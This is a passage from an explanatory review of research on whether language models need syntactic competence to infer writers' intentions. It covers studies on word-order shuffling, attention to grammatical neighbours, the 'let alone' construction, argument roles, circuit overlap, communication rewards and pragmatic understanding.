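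Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, studied how models represent nouns in unexpected roles. They trained classifiers to tell subjects from objects using the vectors of BERT and GPT-2, then tested them on pairs like *The chef chopped the onion* and *The onion chopped the chef*. In the later layers, the classifiers were highly accurate on both versions. The early layers mostly reflected each word's usual role. Since most nouns in ordinary text have their usual role, average accuracy was high in every layer and hid this difference.

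### Whether text can reveal an intention at all

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. Syntax is part of form, so if they are right, better syntax would not bring such a model any closer to understanding what a writer means.

The toy encyclopedia shows what a model can learn under this restriction. The LSTM learned only which propositions go together, so it would have done just as well if Andreas had replaced each proposition with a number. It learned nothing about cats or elephants, but it could still identify the type of author and write accordingly. Andreas's claims require only a representation that tracks differences between writers and affects the text as their intentions would. One can reasonably refuse to call this an understanding of intentions, but that does not refute the argument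 about syntax, because a model without syntax could not form even this limited representation when the writers use the same words.

The objection is stronger for intentions that leave little trace in the text. On the office forum, a model could learn that people who write *Ray helped Lu* often go on to recommend Ray for promotion. But better syntax would not help it learn that a writer secretly owes Ray money if nothing in the text depends on the debt. Andreas accepts that inferring hidden states from text alone is difficult, and suggests that even a small number of documents labelled with their writers' beliefs and goals might help.

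### Formal and functional competence

*Large Language Models* (2023) compares Bender and Koller's distinction between form and meaning with the distinction between **formal** and **functional linguistic competence** in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023). Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, world knowledge and an understanding of other people.

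Mahowald, Blank and colleagues base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. The areas that process language respond to sentences but not to arithmetic, logic or reasoning about other people's mental states. People who have lost almost all their language to severe aphasia may still be able to play chess and handle complicated social situations.

Inferring an intention from a sentence can require both formal and functional competence. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues count deriving a sentence's meaning from its words as formal competence. Working out from *Ray helped Lu* that Ray did the helping is therefore formal, while working out that the writer wants Ray to get the credit is functional. In these terms, Andreas's claim is that some functional tasks depend on formal competence.

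Evidence from aphasia shows that reasoning about intentions does not require syntax, since people with hardly any grammar can still understand others. But these people can also see faces, gestures and what is happening around them, while a model trained only on text lacks these sources of information. The evidence does not contradict the argument, because it does not show that a reader without syntax could tell from a written sentence whether Ray helped Lu or Lu helped Ray.

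Some utterances have no syntax to analyse. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues use Wittgenstein's example of the single word "Water!", which could come from someone dying of thirst, a hiker warning a friend about a hidden stream, or an impatient customer in a restaurant. A listener can tell which is meant only from the situation. Good syntax can also be insufficient when a sentence has plenty of structure. The researchers report that models could recognise the form of *the better the syntax, the better the semantics*, but could struggle to draw inferences from such sentences. A model told that the syntax was better might not infer that the semantics was better too.

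## Experiments on syntax and the modelling of intended meaning

No experiment has yet shown whether inferring a writer's finer intentions requires good syntax. Language models usually learn the form of a rare construction before its meaning, and scrambling the word order of their training text makes them worse at choosing verbs that fit. But most of these experiments measure meaning in a broad sense rather than intentions, and the tests of intentions usually don't vary the model's syntactic ability.

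### What would count as evidence

A single model with poor syntax could refute Andreas's claim if it reliably inferred fine-grained intentions from text in which the choice of words does not reveal them. The 2017 LSTM is not such a model, because it inferred only whether a reviewer liked a product, which individual words usually reveal.

Support is harder to obtain. Models get better at nearly everything as they grow and learn from more text, so their scores for syntax and meaning rise together whether or not one depends on the other. A more convincing experiment would damage a model's syntax and then test it on two kinds of text. In the first, word order carries the intention, as in *Only Ray helped Lu* and *Ray helped only Lu*. In the second, the words carry it, as in *Ray was generous* and *Ray was selfish*. If $A$ is accuracy, the claim predicts that

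$$A_{\text{intact, order}} - A_{\text{damaged, order}} > A_{\text{intact, words}} - A_{\text{damaged, words}}$$

Suppose the damage lowers accuracy from 90% to 55% on the first kind of text and from 95% to 90% on the second. The losses are 35 and 5 points, as the claim predicts. A model that had become worse at everything would lose a similar amount on both.

### Which comes first in training

If a model needs syntax to represent fine intentions, it should learn the syntax first. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points during their training on about 300 billion tokens. They measured formal competence with BLiMP and SyntaxGym, and functional competence with six tests of world knowledge, social reasoning, physical reasoning and common sense.

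Formal competence levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, just over 1% of the way through training. Functional competence appeared later and was still growing when training ended. The three smallest models could not beat chance on many of the functional tests, so that comparison excludes them.

This is the order the claim predicts, but it is weak evidence. Grammar may come first only because it is easier to learn from text or because its tests are easier. Untrained models already scored above chance on the formal tests, so these scores do not come entirely from learned grammar. None of the six functional tests directly measures whether a model can work out what a writer intends. The social reasoning test comes closest, but it makes up only a sixth of the average.

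Functional scores kept rising long after grammar had levelled off, which is more informative. Better grammar, at least of the kind that BLiMP and SyntaxGym measure, cannot have caused most of that rise. This fits Andreas's claim, under which syntax is only a minimum requirement.

A study from 2026 found the opposite order. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, trained small GPT-2 models on four kinds of English: speech to children, adult conversation, books and other published writing, and Wikipedia. Each model had about 10 million tokens of training text and went through it 20 times. The researchers tested verb meaning by replacing the main verb of a real sentence with another of similar frequency:

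- *You can sit out here by me on the other stool.*
- \**You can try out here by me on the other stool.*

The syntax test measured subject-verb agreement, using pairs such as *The painter / \*painters in front of the waiter enjoys*. After one pass through the speech to children, the models chose the verb with the right meaning almost 80% of the time but scored below 60% on agreement. They also learned verb meaning before agreement from the other kinds of text, although agreement caught up faster in the models trained on written text.

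The two studies do not really contradict each other, because their tests make very different demands. A model can prefer "sit" to "try" because "sit" often occurs near "stool", without working out the structure of the sentence. Agreement after "in front of the waiter" is much harder to get right from nearby words. The models' knowledge of verbs was also narrow, since they scored well only on sentences from the kind of text they were trained on. For example, a model trained on speech to children did not do well on verbs in published writing.

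Whether meaning or syntax comes first therefore depends on which parts of each the researchers test. Andreas's claim is about meanings that can be worked out only from a sentence's structure, and the verb test was not designed to isolate those.

### Taking word order out of the training text

We learn more about the role of syntax by removing it from the training data than by watching it develop. In 2021, Sinha, Jia and colleagues trained models like BERT on sentences with their words in random order. After further training on particular tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, many of the models still did well. The researchers concluded that models of this kind succeed on such tasks mostly because they have learned which words occur together. A test of understanding may therefore not require syntax, even if its designers meant it to.

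Padovani and colleagues ran a similar experiment on verb meaning, following a 2025 study by Zhu, McCoy and Frank of speech to children. In one version of the training text, they shuffled the words within each sentence. In another, they kept the word order but replaced nouns, adjectives and adverbs with random words of the same grammatical type, which removed some of the evidence about which words go with which verbs.

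Shuffling did more harm in all four kinds of text. For speech to children, it lowered accuracy on verb meaning by 13 points, from 92.9% to 79.9%. The loss was about the same for adult conversation, and larger for Wikipedia (14.2 points) and the other written text (16.2 points). Padovani and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on syntactic structure than on neighbouring words to learn what verbs mean.

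That conclusion goes a little too far. Shuffling can disturb almost every sentence, while the other method replaced only 10% to 26% of the words, so the two treatments were not equally strong. A model trained only on scrambled text may also do worse on ordinary sentences because they are unfamiliar.

The model trained on shuffled speech still learned a lot. Guessing gives 50% on this test, and this model scored 29.9 points above that, compared with 42.9 points for the model trained on ordinary speech to children. Its advantage over chance was about 70% as large, even though its training data had no useful word order. This comes closer than the other results to showing that a model with hardly any syntax can learn about meaning, but choosing a verb that fits is a much simpler task than inferring a subtle intention.

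### Suppressing attention to grammatical neighbours

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) interfered with the model rather than the text. As BERT learns, some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to "ugly" and another may link it to "builds". These heads developed abruptly, roughly 20,000 to 30,000 steps into training, and BLiMP scores jumped soon afterwards.

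To find out whether the heads were necessary, the researchers trained new models with an extra term in the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i, j)$$

Here $L_{\text{prediction}}$ is the usual error in predicting hidden words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. Training penalises attention between grammatical neighbours when $\lambda$ is positive and rewards it when $\lambda$ is negative.

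When the researchers applied the penalty throughout training, the jump in BLiMP scores did not occur, and the models became worse at predicting words. The reward improved the models early in training but made the final models worse. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps gave the best results, though this advantage faded with longer training. The researchers think that a model that settles on grammatical attention too early misses other useful strategies.

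The experiment is good evidence that grammatical attention helps BERT learn grammar, but it did not test intentions. The damage may be only partly syntactic, because a verb's subject and object are often the words in a sentence that best predict it. A model that must avoid attending to them loses information about the topic as well as the structure.

The study also shows that a skill can matter even when it doesn't correlate with performance. Among ordinary BERT models that differed only in their random starting points, stronger grammatical attention didn't go with better results on the tasks, but preventing this attention altogether made results much worse. If a skill matters only up to a certain level, and every model reaches that level, differences above it won't predict performance. Andreas's claim about syntax could likewise be true even without a correlation.

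### Knowing the form of "let alone" without its meaning

Rare constructions are useful for separating form from meaning because a model can learn which words go together in them without learning what they convey. Someone who writes *I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one* implies that a huge rock would be harder to lift. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, tested 36 models on "let alone" and the similar expressions "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind".

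For the meaning test, they followed the sentence about rocks with either *Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one* or the same sentence with "harder". A model could choose "easier" just because it knows about rocks. The researchers therefore ran the same comparison with "or" in place of "let alone", and counted an item as correct only if "let alone" strengthened the preference. The surprisals here are invented:

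| First sentence | Second sentence with "easier" | Second sentence with "harder" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one* | 20 bits | 26 bits | 6 bits |
| *I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one* | 21 bits | 25 bits | 4 bits |

This model passes because the difference grows from 4 bits to 6. A difference of 6 bits in both rows would have shown that the model had learned about rocks, but given no sign that it had learned what "let alone" means.

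The researchers tested form with sentences such as \**I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one*, which is odd because "let alone" normally needs a negation. Even the smallest models did well on form. Nearly all the models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance on meaning. A few models of about that size scored above 90% on meaning, and most larger ones beat chance. Models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters all failed the meaning test.

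The researchers also followed Pythia-12b through its training. It learned the construction's form early, and its BLiMP score levelled off well before it showed any grasp of the meaning. By the end of training, it could also use that meaning when it contradicted common sense. After *I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one*, it tended to shift towards the claim that tiny rocks are harder to lift. Smaller models relied more on what was plausible.

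To avoid being misled by curves that all rise during training, Scivetti and colleagues compared gains between one saved copy of the model and the next. If $a_t$ is a score at copy $t$, the gain is

$$\Delta a_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$$

Gains in meaning were almost uncorrelated with gains in form or on BLiMP. They correlated moderately (0.48) with gains in knowledge of physical relations, which seems reasonable because the test is about lifting rocks.

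This isn't evidence against Andreas, because the grammar scores had stopped rising before the meaning score started to, which left few gains in grammar to compare. The study also gives Andreas little support. Every model did well on form, so the study couldn't check whether a model with poor form would know the meaning. It does show that knowing the form of a construction is not enough to know its meaning.

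Weissweiler and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2022 with the comparative correlative, as in *the more you read, the more you know*. Some of these gaps may be partly due to poor tests. An earlier test of "let alone" used sentences like *I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate*, which don't indicate why the green crate would be heavier. A small model failed the test, but a person reading quickly might fail it too. Using more natural sentences, Scivetti and colleagues found knowledge of the meaning in much smaller models than earlier researchers had.

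### Who did what to whom

Telling *Ray helped Lu* from *Lu helped Ray* is probably the simplest case in which structure reveals something that the words do not. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested it with sentences in which either person could plausibly perform the action. They began with 94 sentences like the first one here:

| Sentence | Compared with the first sentence |
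|---|---|
| *The lawyer saved the author* | |
| *The author was saved by the lawyer* | Same event, different syntax |
| *The author saved the lawyer* | Opposite event, same syntax |

The researchers took the vector that each model had produced by the end of each sentence and measured how similar the vectors $u$ and $v$ of two sentences were:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

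In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon (an open model with 8 billion parameters), the first sentence was closer to the third than to the second. By contrast, people who rated the same kinds of pair considered the active and passive versions of one event much more alike than two opposite events. The models' vectors therefore reflected the form of the sentence more strongly than who saved whom.

The models may still have worked out who saved whom. In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, using 12 structures such as *The man gave the woman the milk* and *It was the woman who was given the milk by the man*. They trained a simple classifier on ten of the structures to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested it on the other two structures.

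When given the models' vectors as input, the classifier was usually right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when given the weights of a single attention head in BERT, it was right 79% of the time. In most of the sentence structures, this head made the verb attend more to the giver than to the receiver, regardless of where the two words appeared. For comparison, about 70% of people rated sentences with the same giver and receiver as more alike than sentences with the roles reversed.

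The low scores for the vectors may be partly due to the method. Suppose a model stores the roles as a single number, +1 if the man is the giver and −1 if the woman is. The difference between two sentences is then 0 if they have the same giver, and +2 or −2 if they don't. A classifier that draws one line cannot separate 0 from both +2 and −2. If all four combinations are equally common, it will get at most 75% right, even though the model has stored the roles perfectly. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors might contain the information in a form that their classifier could not find.

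They also looked mainly at one point in each sentence, which in three of the models was the final full stop. Papadimitriou and colleagues had distinguished subjects from objects by looking at the nouns themselves. A model may store role information at the nouns and retrieve it when needed, much as it does with the number of a subject.

In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) tested models' predictions instead of their vectors. The models could tell whether a verb was plausible given who was doing what to whom, but none reproduced the pattern of human responses from the replicated experiments. Models evidently use sentence structure to work out roles, though not quite as people do. Neither study tested whether a model that is worse at working out roles is also worse at inferring intentions.

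### Whether grammar and reasoning use the same parts of a model

If a model needs syntax to infer an intention, some of the parts that handle grammar should also be active when it infers one. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for this overlap in five models, using five formal tasks and five functional ones. For each task they found a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to do the task. The circuits usually made up no more than 5% of the model.

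To test a circuit for agreement, they run the model on *The keys on the cabinet* but replace everything outside the circuit with the activity that the model had on *The key on the cabinet*. If the model still predicts "are", the circuit contains what it needs. The researchers then compared circuits in two ways. The first was the share of connections that two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ have in common:

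$$\frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

The second was how well the circuit for one task could perform another.

By the first measure, formal circuits overlapped little with functional circuits or with one another, so the models had no single grammar network like the language areas of the human brain. By the second measure, both kinds of circuit did better on other tasks of their own kind than on tasks of the other kind.

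The two measures can disagree because some connections affect performance more than others. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, they overlap in 20 of 180 distinct connections, or 11%. But if those 20 account for most of each circuit's performance, each circuit may still perform the other's task fairly well.

The method could miss a dependence of functional abilities on grammar, because it finds only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between two inputs. If both inputs have the same structure and differ only in a name or a number, the parts that analyse the structure do the same thing both times. The researchers can then replace the activity of these parts without changing the answer, so the parts are left out of the circuit even if the model needs them.

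Other researchers have looked for specialised parts by copying the methods neuroscientists use to locate brain areas. EPFL's announcement *New preprint* (2025) reports units in 18 models that resemble the brain's language network and others that resemble its network for reasoning about other people's minds. Even if the two groups are quite separate, the second could depend on information from the first.

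### Rewarding successful communication

Communication might in turn help a model learn syntax. Children learn to talk partly by finding out whether others understand them, while a base model only predicts text. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) tried to give a model a similar incentive to be clear.

One model, the speaker, read a passage and wrote a summary of it. A second model, the listener, had to answer a question about the passage from the summary alone. The speaker then received a reward $R$ between 0 and 1 for how closely the listener's answer matched the correct one. To discourage the speaker from simply copying the passage, the researchers usually subtracted a penalty, for instance for length:

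$$\text{score} = (1 - \lambda)\,R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{length of summary}}{\text{length of passage}}$$

They first checked whether grammar mattered to the listener. It answered less accurately when they scrambled the words within sentences, and the more they scrambled, the worse it did. Bad grammar should therefore have cost the speaker some of its reward. (The listener had learned from ordinary text, so it may have struggled partly because scrambled text was unfamiliar.)

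The reward still did not improve the speaker's grammar. A speaker pretrained on only 70 million tokens soon produced nonsense once the game began. Fully pretrained speakers learned to earn more reward when there was no penalty, mainly by writing longer summaries. But their BLiMP scores did not improve, and a grammar checker found no fewer errors.

With a strong penalty for length, the speakers began to leave out small words such as articles, as in a telegram. Removing the most common small words from a passage had hardly hindered the listener, so an ungrammatical summary could score higher than a grammatical one by being shorter. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a grammatical summary with a reward of 0.8 that is 60% as long as the passage scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, while a telegraphic one with a reward of only 0.7 that is 30% as long scores 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2. A penalty based on how surprising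 the summary was to the listener largely prevented these omissions.

The failure is only weak evidence that communication cannot teach syntax. The pretrained speaker scored close to chance on BLiMP before the experiment, which suggests that the test was a poor fit for this type of model, and training on the game lasted only 240 steps. The experiment still shows that a model can get better at conveying information without getting better at grammar, at least when the listener is tolerant.

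### Tests of what a speaker means

Pragmatics is the study of how people convey more than their words literally mean. In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2023), models and people chose between interpretations of what a speaker meant in seven kinds of task, including irony, metaphor and indirect requests. The largest models were highly accurate, and when they were wrong, they tended to choose the literal meaning over other wrong answers, as people did. The models had more trouble when understanding the speaker depended on noticing a breach of social expectations, as it often does with jokes.

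Large models can therefore infer some intentions that go beyond the literal meaning of a sentence. This is weak evidence of syntactic competence, because the difficulty in such tasks usually lies in interpreting the situation. As with the cry of "Water!", a listener can tell only from the situation whether *It's cold in here* is a complaint about the heating or a request to close the window. A model with modest syntactic competence might do well on many such items. This would not refute Andreas, since his claim matters most when the intended meaning depends on sentence structure.

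Andreas's two examples of a model keeping track of people's beliefs have the same limitation. He had text-davinci-002 continue a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected both to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was wrong. The words "physicist" and "never seen" are enough to produce the difference.

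*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that models acquire pragmatic inference while learning to produce language, because they cannot do it before that training. This is plausible, but training on language teaches models words, facts and typical situations as well as syntax, so the argument does not show which of these pragmatic inference depends on.

Text-davinci-002 is a clearer example of a model that has good syntax but doesn't reliably model intentions. It did almost perfectly on most of Hu, Mahowald and colleagues' sentence pairs, but it also wrote the self-contradictory passage about grilled cheese.
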